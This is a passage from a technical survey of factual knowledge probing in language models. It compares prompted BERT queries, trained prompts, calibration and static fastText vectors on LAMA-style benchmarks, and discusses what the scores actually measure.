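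That conclusion is a little too strong. Always giving the most common answer would score only 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, so BERT's 16.5% has to come largely from the subject, perhaps from its name or from an association unrelated to the relation. The fall from 30.4% also mixes two causes, because WIKI-UNI differs from LAMA in its facts as well as its answer distribution. Jiang and colleagues had already reweighted LAMA's own facts so that each object counts equally. On that measure, BERT-large's score with hand-written prompts fell from 32.3% to 25.7%, and the score for always choosing the most common object fell from 22.0% to 2.2%. Some of the larger drop on WIKI-UNI may therefore come from harder facts.

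*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) investigates the same suspicion by causally linking models' predictions to properties of their training data.

Cao and colleagues' other experiment separates predicting the right type of answer from ranking candidates within that type. They put ten solved examples, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", in front of each query. None of the examples had the correct answer as its object. Precision rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. But among candidates of the right type, the correct answer moved up in 33% of cases, moved down in 31% and stayed where it was in the rest. The examples helped BERT predict the right type of answer, such as a city, but hardly helped it pick the correct one.

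### Clues in the subject's name

The LAMA-UHN filters showed that names help BERT guess answers. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, measured how many of LAMA's answers could be guessed from names without a language model. They took about 1,000 triples per relation from outside LAMA and fitted a Naive Bayes classifier, which here counts how often each word in a subject's name occurs with each object.

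The classifier scored 24.6% on LAMA, compared with 31.1% for BERT-base with hand-written prompts. It did best on manufacturers (62.0%), where it learned that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala, and on memberships (59.6%), where it learned that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. Both are patterns in names, so a correct answer based on them is weak evidence of knowledge about the particular car or association.

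BEAR excludes subjects whose names resemble the answer, which removes cases like the Impala. But a filter that compares strings would not catch a typical French first name, so this distortion can remain in a balanced test set.

### What a trained prompt learns

If wording matters so much, an obvious step is to let an optimiser choose it. AutoPrompt, published in 2020, searches for the sequence of tokens that best elicits the right objects on a set of training triples. Its prompts are often gibberish. The one for "position held" is the subject followed by "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", and with it BERT answers "bishop" to every LAMA question about that relation.

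Zhong and colleagues went further with OptiPrompt, which drops the requirement that a prompt consist of words. It places a few vectors $v_1,\dots,v_m$ around the subject and the blank, leaves the model's weights unchanged, and adjusts the vectors step by step to maximise the average log probability of the correct objects,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(o_i\mid s_i,v_1,\dots,v_m)$$

where the pairs $(s_i,o_i)$ are the n = 800 training examples for relation r. Accuracy on LAMA rose from AutoPrompt's 42.2% to 48.6%. The one exception to the improvement was capitals, in both directions, where hand-written prompts scored 68.0% and the best version of OptiPrompt 60.7%.

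The increase from 42.2% to 48.6% shows that BERT knows more of LAMA's facts than AutoPrompt had found only if the prompt adds no information of its own. Earlier work assumed that it adds none, on the grounds that learning where Dante was born reveals nothing about where John Donne was born. However, 800 such examples do reveal which answers are common. In LAMA, the answer is Antarctica for 72% of the questions about continents and French for 60% of those about native languages.

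To test whether prompts exploit this, Zhong and colleagues trained OptiPrompt on a network with BERT's architecture but random weights. This network has had no pretraining, so its correct answers can only come from the prompt's training data. On a slightly reduced version of LAMA, OptiPrompt scored 50.8% with the real BERT-base and 19.9% with the random network. With the random network, it scored 72.3% on continents by always answering Antarctica. AutoPrompt got no correct answers from the random network, but it still learned to favour common answers with the real BERT.

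Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 would not isolate what BERT knows, because BERT may know some of the facts that the random network predicted correctly, and a prompt may exploit regularities better in a network that already represents words. Zhong and colleagues instead divided LAMA into an easy part and a hard part. The easy part contains every fact that at least one of three controls predicted correctly: the Naive Bayes classifier, a BERT with random weights fine-tuned on the training triples, or a BERT with random token embeddings fine-tuned on the same triples. The hard part contains the remaining facts.

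| BERT-base's accuracy on | Hand-written prompts | Hand-written or paraphrased | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,546 easy facts | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| 23,493 hard facts | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| All 34,039 facts | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt beats the hand-written prompts by 26.7 points on the easy facts but by only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its apparent gain in knowledge probably comes from training. OptiPrompt's gain over AutoPrompt shrinks less, from 7.4 points on the easy facts to 6.3 on the hard ones. Some hard facts may still follow from patterns that the three controls missed.

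Methods that change the prompt only slightly have the same problem to a lesser degree. Jiang and colleagues' paraphrased prompt for "position held" just adds "a" before the blank in the hand-written prompt. This raises the share of queries BERT answers with "bishop" from 9.5% to 50.9%, although "bishop" is the correct answer for only 27.3%.

### Conveying the relation by example

Wu and colleagues tried to avoid having to choose a wording. Their input is a list of subject-object pairs that share a relation, followed by the subject being queried. A query for Einstein's year of birth might be "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". No word names the relation, so the model has to infer it from the pairs. It can do this because text that starts with a pattern usually continues it.

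The study used 50 example pairs in each prompt, after finding that the models tested needed different numbers of examples before their accuracy levelled off. Including wrong birth years for real Nobel laureates sharply lowered the probability of correct answers near those errors in the list, whereas including invented people with invented birth years made little difference.

On 12 relations, four open models produced 61% of the facts in free generation when prompted with the lists, compared with 45% for hand-written prompts and 32% for mined ones. Part of this gain came from showing the models what an answer should look like. When the models had to choose among 100 objects of the same relation, they got 78% right with the lists, 71% with hand-written prompts and 50% with mined ones. Every candidate in that test was already of the right type, so the remaining seven-point gain over hand-written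 prompts suggests that the lists also help the models rank candidates, unlike the ten examples that Cao and colleagues gave to BERT.

Wu and colleagues then put worded prompts back into the list, between each subject and its object. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell. The fifty pairs had already conveyed the relation and the words only repeated it, so this result does not show that the relation is unimportant to the model. The test also covered just one relation, the original broadcaster of a programme. Wording might add more where the pairs are ambiguous, as with France–Paris and Spain–Madrid, which fit both "capital" and "largest city".

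List queries and worded prompts therefore test slightly different things. If a model continues "France Paris Spain Madrid Germany" with "Berlin", it has matched a pattern between countries and cities. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that the model connects the pattern with the word "capital". A worded prompt tests that connection, but does not show that the model treats Berlin and Paris alike. The list query resembles the offset method for word analogies, but it gives 50 example pairs instead of one and uses a whole network instead of a subtraction.

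They present the method as free of the side information that worded prompts can carry, which seems too optimistic because a list of 50 pairs also shows the model which objects are frequent. If a third of the programmes in the list were first shown on the BBC, the BBC is a good guess for the next one.

### Using confidence to separate knowledge from guesses

Precision at one gives the same credit for a lucky guess as for a fact the model is sure of. If a model's confidence were reliable, it could help to separate them. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested this on BEAR. They converted the sentence scores $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_K$ of a question's K candidates into probabilities that add up to 1, and took the largest as the model's confidence:

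$$\text{confidence}=\max_i\frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\ell_k}}$$

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. To measure calibration error, Kissling and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence into 20 equal groups and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Nearly all models were overconfident. BERT-base, a masked model, answered about 18% of the questions correctly, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by 45 points on average. The gap was 15 points for OPT-6.7B and 8 for Gemma-7B, both left-to-right models. Masked models had larger gaps than left-to-right models even when their accuracy was similar, perhaps because masked models' sentence scores are not true probabilities.

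Using five paraphrases of each template greatly reduced the gap, to 2 points for OPT-6.7B and 22 for BERT-base. Kissling and colleagues added up the confidence of the paraphrases that gave the chosen answer and divided by five, so disagreement lowers the result. The comparison is not exact, because the method takes the least confident of the five answers as the model's prediction, so the gap is measured on a different set of answers.

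Counting how many paraphrases agreed, without weighting them by confidence, worked much worse. This fits Cao and colleagues' findings. A model biased towards a common object can give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase, so agreement alone is poor evidence of knowledge.

### Facts that models hold but do not state

The opposite error occurs when a query fails to bring out a fact the model has learned. Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked answers better than the models' outputs did, and one of their examples shows how far the scoring rules can disagree. The question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine.

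When Gemma 2 was prompted for an answer, it assigned "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. In 1,000 attempts, it never generated "Volvo Buses", the answer in the data set. When the researchers prompted it to judge whether each proposed answer was true, "Volvo Buses" scored 0.98, but so did "BMW Group". The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones. Across the study, prompting the model to verify answers worked better than scoring how likely it was to generate them, with or without an adjustment for length, for every model and relation.

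The probe needs the same scrutiny as OptiPrompt, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on about 2,000 questions from the same four relations they tested it on. They kept the test facts out of its training and chose relations they considered hard to guess. But two of these were manufacturers and record labels, on which a randomly initialised BERT that Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned scored 70.2% and 37.5% in LAMA. A probe that had only learned to rank answers higher when they contain a word from the question would also have ranked the Volvo answers first. The LAMA figures don't carry over directly, because the probe's questions come from a different collection and the model itself produced the wrong answers, but they do make the size of the gap less certain than its existence.

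Evidence that does not depend on a trained probe supports the same conclusion. Calderon and colleagues found that models were worse at answering a question when it reversed the order in which the source text mentions the two entities, but no worse at picking the right answer from multiple-choice options. Frontier models also encoded obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of obscure facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not state directly.

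*The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models develop the abilities to recognise a fact and to recall it at different points in training, in a consistent order across model families and sizes. A model can therefore score differently when it chooses from a set of candidates than when it generates an answer freely, even if the prompt is not at fault, because the two tests measure different abilities.

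*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) proposes a test that supplies the first token of the correct answer and leaves the model to produce the rest. A first token narrows down the possible answers even for a model that knows nothing about the subject, so the control supplies the first token of a wrong answer of the same type and prior probability. The test requires no training or access to hidden states, so it avoids the main worry about probes.

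### Lower bounds and lucky guesses

The argument that a prompt gives a lower bound on what a model knows is partly sound, because a failed prompt shows only that this wording, with this scoring rule, did not produce the fact. Another prompt might, and nobody can try them all. With BERT-base, Jiang and colleagues found that at least one of their prompts was right for 52.6% of LAMA's facts, 13 points more than their best way of combining the prompts achieved.

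But the bound holds only if every success is knowledge, and with dozens of prompts the chance that one of them hits the right answer by luck goes up as well. Suppose that a model knows a share κ of the facts, that the prompt elicits a share ε of those, and that the model guesses correctly on a share g of all the others. Then

$$P@1=\kappa\varepsilon+(1-\kappa\varepsilon)\,g$$

With κ = 0.30, ε = 0.70 and g = 0.20, the score is 0.37. This exceeds the 0.30 that the model knows, even though the prompt elicits only 70% of that knowledge. The score is certain to be a lower bound on the model's knowledge only when g is zero. A prompt can raise the score by eliciting more of that knowledge, which raises ε, or by fitting the distribution of the answers, which raises g.

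The controls in these studies estimate g. Always choosing the most common object shows how well answers can be guessed from the distribution of objects alone, and the Naive Bayes classifier adds what can be guessed from names. Neither covers guesses based on a real association between two entities, such as naming Vienna as Mozart's birthplace because the two often appear together. Running relation-blind retrieval over the same candidates gives an estimate for such guesses.

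## Static word vectors against BERT on the same facts

In 2021, Dufter and colleagues gave BERT a prompted query and fastText only the subject's name, and had both choose from the same candidate answers. fastText scored slightly higher, at 41.2% against BERT's 39.6%.

### The test and its English results

The English test used 33,981 triples from the T-REx part of LAMA, with each relation's own objects as the candidates. BERT-base filled in LAMA's hand-written templates, such as "Paris is the capital of ...". For a candidate with several tokens, the researchers averaged the tokens' log probabilities.

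The fastText vectors were trained on Wikipedia text split into tokens, with 300 numbers per token, and then used for relation-blind retrieval. Static vectors take little compute to retrain, so vocabularies of different sizes were tested. Changing BERT's vocabulary would have meant repeating its whole pretraining.

| Method | Vocabulary | LAMA | LAMA-UHN | LAMA, correct object in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
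| Most frequent object | none | 22.0% | 23.7% | 48.0% |
| BERT-base | 30,000 | 39.6% | 30.7% | 64.1% |
| fastText, BERT's vocabulary | 30,000 | 26.9% | 16.8% | 48.7% |
| fastText, new vocabulary | 30,000 | 16.4% | 5.8% | 26.3% |
| fastText, new vocabulary | 120,000 | 34.3% | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| fastText, new vocabulary | 250,000 | 37.7% | 29.0% | 62.7% |
| fastText, new vocabulary | 500,000 | 39.9% | 31.8% | 65.4% |
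| fastText, new vocabulary | 1,000,000 | 41.2% | 33.4% | 66.8% |

FastText's lead of 1.6 points is too small to show that it is the better method. BERT had only one hand-written template for each relation, and Jiang and colleagues had raised BERT-base's accuracy by 3.0 points just by picking a better template for each. They measured that gain with the model ranking 21,000 tokens, and Dufter and colleagues argue that wording matters less when the model chooses only among answers of the right type. Even so, BERT would need only about half that gain to match fastText.

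On LAMA-UHN, which leaves out facts that are easy to guess from names, BERT's score drops by 8.9 points and fastText's by 7.8, so fastText's lead grows to 2.7 points. Dufter and colleagues take the larger lead as a sign that misleading names affect fastText less. But the drops differ by only about one point, and the name filter targets BERT's associations, not fastText's.

The safer reading is that the two methods are about equally accurate on this test. Even that is surprising, because nearest-neighbour retrieval with static vectors is given only the subject and a list of possible answers.

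### What a larger vocabulary contributes

With BERT's vocabulary, fastText scored 26.9%, which is 12.7 points below BERT and not far above the score from always giving the most frequent object. fastText's lead therefore comes from the larger vocabulary.

A larger vocabulary helps because it splits fewer names into pieces. The average of the vectors for "Mara" and "is" contains little about the actor Jean Marais. With a million tokens, a surname like this is much more likely to have its own vector, learned from the sentences it appears in. To check this, Dufter and colleagues grouped the facts by the number of tokens in the subject, using the same vocabulary for both methods. fastText's accuracy dropped as the number of tokens rose, while BERT's stayed stable. BERT can evidently build a useful representation of a name from its pieces, whereas averaging loses much of the information.

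The choice of tokens in a vocabulary matters as well as its size. With 30,000 tokens newly chosen from Wikipedia, fastText scored only 16.4%, compared with 26.9% when it used BERT's 30,000 tokens. This is probably because LAMA contains only single-token objects, so BERT's vocabulary has a separate vector for most of the answers, while a new vocabulary of the same size may not.

The small vocabularies also did especially badly on LAMA-UHN. The new 30,000-token vocabulary lost 10.6 of its 16.4 points there. Much of its success on LAMA probably came from subjects and answers that share pieces of their names.

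Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found a similar benefit from storing names whole. Barenholtz used linear regression on Wikipedia2Vec vectors to predict the coordinates of places and the years in which historical figures died. Wikipedia2Vec learns vectors for words and for whole Wikipedia articles. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name explained 61% of the variance in latitude, while the vector for the place's article explained 79%. For years of death, the figures were 65% and 80%. Article vectors have the further advantage of distinguishing between people or places that share a name.

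Whole-name vectors can help BERT too. When Poerner and colleagues gave BERT an entity's vector alongside the spelled-out name, its accuracy on LAMA rose well above the original model's. BERT's layers seem to compensate only partly for its small vocabulary.

The larger vocabulary also takes more space. A million vectors of 300 numbers each make a table of 300 million numbers, while BERT-base has about 110 million parameters in total. At 250,000 tokens, the table holds 75 million numbers and fastText is still 1.9 points behind BERT. It overtakes BERT only at 500,000 tokens, when the table holds 150 million numbers. These counts leave out fastText's additional vectors for character sequences. Dufter and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between storing many names separately and learning to compose them from a few pieces.

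### Nine other languages

For the other languages, Dufter and colleagues used translated versions of LAMA and a single multilingual BERT with a vocabulary of 110,000 tokens. They trained separate fastText vectors on each language's Wikipedia. The table gives fastText's score with the largest vocabulary tested.

| Language | Most frequent object | Multilingual BERT | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21.9% | 17.2% | 31.7% |
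| Finnish | 21.3% | 20.6% | 30.9% |
| German | 22.3% | 31.5% | 32.5% |
| Hebrew | 22.9% | 17.5% | 33.7% |
| Japanese | 21.3% | 15.1% | 27.0% |
| Korean | 21.7% | 18.9% | 31.5% |
| Spanish | 21.6% | 33.6% | 36.6% |
| Thai | 23.7% | 13.5% | 31.8% |
| Turkish | 23.5% | 33.8% | 36.1% |

fastText won in every language, and in six of the nine the multilingual BERT did worse than always giving the most frequent object. The number of triples ranges from about 8,000 for Thai to 29,000 for German, so scores are comparable only within a row.

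Dufter and colleagues report that the gap is much larger outside the Indo-European family. Turkish is an exception, as its gap of 2.3 points is smaller than Spanish's.

These results are weaker evidence about prompted queries in general than the English ones. The multilingual BERT shares its vocabulary and parameters among many languages, while each set of fastText vectors covers only one. Even in English, the multilingual model scored 36.3%, 3.3 points below the English-only BERT. The study did not include a BERT trained only on Arabic or Thai, so the large gaps may arise because the multilingual model covers too many languages. The scoring rule, which treats the tokens of a name as independent, may also have contributed if many candidates have several tokens.

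### Different answers and different mistakes

The two methods reach similar totals, but BERT's answers are less varied. The average relation has 151 possible objects, of which BERT's answers included 85 and fastText's 119. For a given relation, one object tended to dominate BERT's predictions, often the one that is most frequently correct.

Dufter and colleagues then removed the triples whose correct answer is the relation's most frequent object. BERT's accuracy fell from 39.6% to 35.7%, while fastText's rose from 41.2% to 42.5%, so fastText's lead grew from 1.6 points to 6.8.

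These figures also allow a rough estimate for the removed triples. They make up 22% of the average relation, which is why always giving the most frequent object scores 22.0%. If the share were the same in every relation, BERT's accuracy on them would be

$$\frac{39.6-0.78\times 35.7}{0.22}\approx 53\%$$

and fastText's about 37%. The real shares vary widely between relations, so these numbers are only approximate, but they suggest that BERT does better when the answer is common and fastText when it is not. Dufter and colleagues leave the reason for BERT's narrower preferences open. Cao and colleagues' finding that BERT keeps giving the same few answers when the correct ones are spread evenly points to a bias in its predictions.

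The paper prints about four examples per relation, roughly half of them facts that only BERT got right and half facts that only fastText got right. For birthplace, place of death and place of work, the correct answer was London in all six of the printed examples that only BERT got right. In the six that only fastText got right, the answers were Antwerp, Lahore, Vienna, Bologna, Riga and Madrid. BERT also predicted that the opera composers Giulio Caccini and Nicolas Dalayrac played jazz, and that the saxophonist Kenny G plays the guitar.

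fastText's typical errors come from its ignorance of the relation. Asked for a twin city of Vienna, it returned Vienna. It also had Ukraine and Afghanistan bordering themselves, and Malta maintaining diplomatic relations with Malta. The researchers evidently did not exclude the subject from the candidates. Excluding it might have raised fastText's score on these relations, so 41.2% may slightly understate what relation-blind retrieval can do.

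Other errors come from having one vector for all the meanings of a word. fastText gave Gary as the birthplace of Rob Lee, Fowler as that of Henry Mayhew, and Chapman as the place where George Frampton died. All three are towns but also common personal names, and the vector for "Gary" probably reflects the name's use for people more than for the city in Indiana. For the language of *The Vampyre*, a horror story written in English, fastText returned Gothic, which is associated with horror fiction but is not the language of the text.

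Word associations sometimes gave fastText the correct answer when BERT, queried with a template, was wrong. For example, fastText matched Steve Jobs with Apple, while BERT chose Microsoft. It also named Strasbourg as the capital of the French region Grand Est, while BERT chose Paris. Asked what Florence is the capital of, fastText answered Tuscany and BERT answered Italy. For Canberra, BERT correctly answered Australia, while fastText answered Queensland.

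The examples come only from facts that one method got right and the other got wrong, so they do not show how common any of these errors is.

### The energy comparison

Training the English fastText vectors took about five hours on a server that drew at most 618 watts. For BERT, Dufter and colleagues used a published estimate of 79 hours at 12,041 watts. Including cooling and other overheads, the totals are about 5 kilowatt-hours for fastText and 1,507 for BERT, so fastText used 0.3% as much energy. Carbon emissions have the same ratio because they are calculated by multiplying both energy figures by the same factor.

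Dufter and colleagues conclude that researchers should try baselines that need little compute before crediting a large model with an ability. This advice holds whichever method scores slightly higher. The energy ratio is less useful for deciding which model to train, because the energy used to train BERT also produced a network that can predict the type of an answer, process whole sentences and learn many other tasks.

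### Do similar scores mean similar mechanisms?

One of the two conclusions Dufter and colleagues draw is that claims about language models as knowledge bases need caution. Their results support this well. A method that ignores the relation scores 41.2%, so BERT's 39.6% on the same test is not enough to show that BERT knows which relation holds between two entities.

They also suggest that BERT may answer such queries largely by learning associations between entities and then searching for the most similar candidate of the right type, much as fastText does. They put this cautiously, but the claim needs more evidence than similar scores.

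To begin with, the two methods may succeed on different facts. Let a be BERT's accuracy, b fastText's, and x the share of facts that both get right. The totals only require that

$$\max(0,\;a+b-1)\;\le\;x\;\le\;\min(a,b)$$

With accuracies of 39.6% and 41.2%, the two methods could both be right on anywhere from 0 to 39.6% of the facts. If success with one method were independent of success with the other, the overlap would be about 16%. The paper does not report the actual figure. Its examples show disagreements in both directions across the relations, but it printed only disagreements, so they don't show how often both methods are right.

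Closely related models with similar scores can predict different facts correctly. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, tested three versions of BERT on an enlarged LAMA-UHN with many templates per relation. Their average accuracies were 11.0%, 11.0% and 13.6%. On average, one version correctly predicted only 69.1% of the facts that another version got right.

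Even a large overlap would leave the mechanism open. BERT's last step is itself a kind of similarity search. Leaving aside a constant for each token, it scores a single-token candidate c by

$$h_r(s)\cdot e_c$$

where $e_c$ is the candidate's vector and $h_r(s)$ is the vector that BERT computes at the blank from the subject s and the template for relation r. fastText compares $e_c$ with $e_s$, which is the same for every relation. Both methods therefore look for a nearby vector, and what matters is how BERT uses the relation to compute $h_r(s)$.

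One way to make the suggestion testable is to suppose that BERT's score splits into two parts:

$$h_r(s)\cdot e_c\;\approx\;f(s,c)+g(r,c)$$

Here f measures the association between subject and candidate, and g measures how well the candidate suits the relation, including its type and how common it is as an answer. In such a model, switching from birthplace to place of death changes each candidate's score by the same amount for every subject. The switch might raise Vienna's score relative to Salzburg's for Mozart, who was born in Salzburg and died in Vienna, but it would do so equally for someone who was born in Vienna and died in Salzburg. A model that has learned where both people were born and died would raise Vienna's relative score for Mozart and lower it for the other person. Precision at one on LAMA cannot distinguish these two kinds of model, because it does not compare how scores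 change between relations for different subjects.

BERT's preference for common objects suggests that it does more than search for neighbours of the subject, though it may only be adding a guess based on the relation. The same nearest-neighbour search over BERT's own hidden states also did much worse than the prompted query, which is hard to explain if the query only finds neighbours.

Barenholtz's experiments show that similar figures for variance explained can hide a large difference in error. When used to predict the coordinates of places, vectors for Wikipedia articles explained 79% of the variance in both latitude and longitude, while the hidden states of Pythia-2.8B, a left-to-right model, explained 77% and 81%. But the median error was 2,448 kilometres for the article vectors and 1,192 for Pythia.

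Barenholtz also tested how much information a model's hidden states share with static vectors. In Llama-2-7B, a regression on the hidden states explained 88% of the variance in both coordinates. When the part of the hidden states that a linear map could predict from static vectors was removed, the regression explained only 27–39%. Most of the geographical information it used was therefore also available from static vectors. Much of this shared information was which country a place is in, since removing country identity alone reduced the explained variance to at most 1%. Llama's hidden states still ordered places within a country better than static word vectors did, though not well. The removal test is stronger evidence of shared content than similar scores are, but it does not show that the model uses that content when it answers a question.

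### What each score measures

fastText's 41.2% is not a measurement of BERT at all. The calculation uses only Wikipedia's text, the subject's name and the candidates, and would give the same number if BERT did not exist. It shows how many of LAMA's questions one can answer from the company that words keep in Wikipedia. LAMA's triples were themselves matched to sentences from Wikipedia, which may make the test especially favourable to such vectors. BERT's training text also included books, and the researchers trained fastText on a Wikipedia dump from October 2020, two years after BERT's release.

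*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) also provides direct evidence that static vectors are a poor substitute for a large model's internal vectors. It compared which concepts different models place close together. Large language models agreed with each other much more than with word2vec or GloVe, at every layer.

The candidate list also gave both methods the right type of answer. BERT can often infer the type from the template, but static vectors cannot, and Dufter and colleagues acknowledge that fastText would do poorly without the list. They say BERT may still be the better model for the task as a whole, since they tested only ranking. They suggest combining BERT with a larger vocabulary and leave adding a relation vector to future work.

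### Whether the result holds for larger models

Henlein and Mehler (2022), in *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?*, also found static vectors surprisingly competitive with BERT. They tested models on which objects belong in which rooms, which parts belong to which objects, and which objects go with which actions. They trained small classifiers on the vectors and scored them with a correlation that runs from 0 to 1. The best static vectors scored 0.70 on rooms, 0.65 on parts and 0.68 on actions. BERT-base scored 0.78, 0.49 and 0.71, and GPT-J, a left-to-right model with 6 billion parameters, scored 0.74, 0.62 and 0.69.

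Training a classifier for each set of questions gives static vectors information about the relation that they did not have in Dufter and colleagues' tests. With plain cosine similarity, fastText scored only 0.30, 0.28 and 0.51, while GPT-J's best prompted scores were 0.56, 0.43 and 0.56. The data sets were small, and Henlein and Mehler warn that the classifiers may have overfitted. They also note that the models differ too much in size and training data to support conclusions about their architectures.

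A year later, Ushio, Camacho Collados and Schockaert (2023) tested models on a related task in *A RelEntLess Benchmark for Modelling Graded Relations between Named Entities*. The models had to rank pairs of names by how well they fit a relation such as "influenced by" or "known for", and seven people had rated the pairs. Larger prompted models did far better than a baseline that used only the cosine between the two names' fastText vectors, so that its score for a pair would be the same under any relation.

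The baseline's rankings had an average correlation of 17% with the human rankings. Flan-T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, reached 62% and GPT-4 reached 57%, while the average annotator's correlation with the others was 77%. On "influenced by", the baseline scored 7% and GPT-3 scored 64%. Size alone did not produce the gap, since the original T5 with 11 billion parameters, which lacks Flan-T5's instruction training, scored only 20% with the better of its two prompts.

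The larger models still made mistakes that look like association. Flan-T5-XXL, OPT-13B and GPT-3 ranked Armenia and Azerbaijan, which have fought wars against each other, among the best examples of allies. OPT-13B and GPT-3 also ranked Coca-Cola and Pepsi among the best examples of "known for". Ushio and colleagues observed that many of the wrongly favoured pairs were closely related but did not satisfy the relation.

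The evidence about larger models on LAMA's own relations is indirect. Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, which scored 59.7% without examples and 82.1% after seeing four examples that used the same template. It had no candidate list, whereas fastText had one when it scored 33.4% on LAMA-UHN. The scores are not directly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues added facts, accepted alternative names and multiple correct objects, and counted an answer as right if the correct name appeared anywhere in the output. But the gap is so wide that fastText would be unlikely to still outscore a large model that had the same list.

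Nobody appears to have repeated the 2021 test with a current large model, so its ranking is a result about BERT that may not hold for today's models. The test would be easy to repeat on BEAR, which Kissling and colleagues have already used to compare masked and left-to-right models. Because BEAR's answers are balanced, a model would gain no advantage by preferring common objects. The repeat would still need a static baseline that ranks the same candidates by cosine similarity.

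## Taking neighbours from a transformer's own hidden states

To run relation-blind retrieval on BERT instead of fastText, an experimenter has to reduce BERT's hidden states to a single vector per entity. BERT produces a hidden state for every token, at every layer, in every sentence, and an entity's nearest neighbour depends on how the experimenter reduces them.

### From many hidden states to one vector

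The simplest input is a bare name, such as "Austria", but models are not trained on single words, and the results are poor. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021) describes earlier work in which vectors from bare words performed "dismally" on standard tests of word vectors. The alternative was to collect a word's vectors from many sentences and combine them. Averaging them worked better than taking the maximum or minimum in each dimension.

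Bare names cause a further problem in GPT-2. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that pairs of tokens at the start of the input had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 in layers 2 to 11, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. A bare one-token name is always at the start, so "Austria" and "banana" would look almost identical by cosine similarity.

Real sentences avoid this and can also separate meanings that share a name. If all the sentences are about the city of Gary, the vector should contain less information about the personal name. But a word's vector also picks up information from the rest of its sentence. A vector for Vienna taken from "Vienna is the capital of Austria" may contain both the relation and the country, in which case retrieval is no longer relation-blind. Averaging over many varied sentences reduces these effects. Timkey and van Schijndel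 used 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences per word in their tests.

When the tokenizer splits a name, one must also choose whether to use the last piece's hidden state or average over all the pieces. In a left-to-right model, only the last piece of "Marais" can reflect the whole name, because the hidden state for "Mara" cannot depend on the "is" that follows. Averaging therefore mixes in a state that can reflect only part of the name. But the last piece's hidden state also serves to predict the next word, so two names may be close just because similar words tend to follow them. In BERT, every piece can draw on all the others, so averaging should do less harm.

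The choice of layer matters because a word's vectors vary more from sentence to sentence in the upper layers. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found this in BERT, GPT-2 and the older model ELMo. Ethayarajh also built one vector per word from each layer, using the direction that best accounts for the word's vectors in different sentences. For BERT, the cosines between these vectors correlated with human similarity ratings at 0.315 for layer 1 and 0.233 for layer 12, compared with 0.239 for fastText. In every layer of every model, a single vector explained less than 5% of the variation in a word's hidden states on average, so any one-vector summary discards most of what the model computes about a word in context.

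### BERT's own neighbours on LAMA

Dufter and colleagues fed BERT each subject and candidate as a bare name, averaged the hidden states at each layer, and searched for nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. The search was most accurate at the first two layers, but at every layer it was much less accurate than BERT's prompted answers.

One explanation is that these vectors lack the facts. A hidden state computed from "Austria" alone may contain little information about Vienna, and BERT may add that information only when prompted for the capital. The other explanation is that the vectors encode the connection between Austria and Vienna, but cosine similarity does not reveal it.

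The advantage of the first two layers fits both readings. These layers are closest to BERT's static input table, so their vectors may preserve word associations that later layers overwrite. Cosine similarity is also least distorted in these layers. Dufter and colleagues took the result as a sign that BERT needs context to build good representations, and suggested extracting vectors from real sentences in future work. Their experiment cannot show whether the vectors lacked the facts or the method failed to retrieve them, because they read the vectors in only one way.

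### Cosine, prompts and classifiers on the same models

Henlein and Mehler used several methods to measure what the same models know. For pairs of household objects and rooms, such as a fridge and a kitchen, they took the correct strength of association from labelled videos of real interiors.

For the cosine measure, they put each word into short sentences such as "This is a fridge", took a vector for the word from each, and averaged the cosines between the object's vectors and the room's. For masked models, the prompted measure was how much more probable a room became when the sentence named the object:

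$$\text{score}=\log\frac{P(\text{kitchen}\mid\text{sentence naming the fridge})}{P(\text{kitchen}\mid\text{same sentence with the fridge hidden})}$$

Henlein and Mehler also did the reverse, predicting the object from the room. They trained the classifiers on labelled examples to predict an object's room from its vector alone, and tested them on objects left out of training. The vectors were built from the same sentences as for cosine.

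The table gives each measure's correlation with the correct strengths. For the two GPT models, it shows the better of two versions of each prompt score.

| Model | Cosine | Prompt for object | Prompt for room | Five-neighbour classifier | Neural classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| BERT-large | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
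| GPT-2 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| GPT-J | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.74 |

For rooms, cosine scored higher than both prompts in BERT-base but lower than both in GPT-J. Cosine ranks GPT-J's knowledge of rooms below BERT-base's, while the prompts rank it above. For objects and actions, BERT-base's cosine score of 0.53 equalled its better prompt score.

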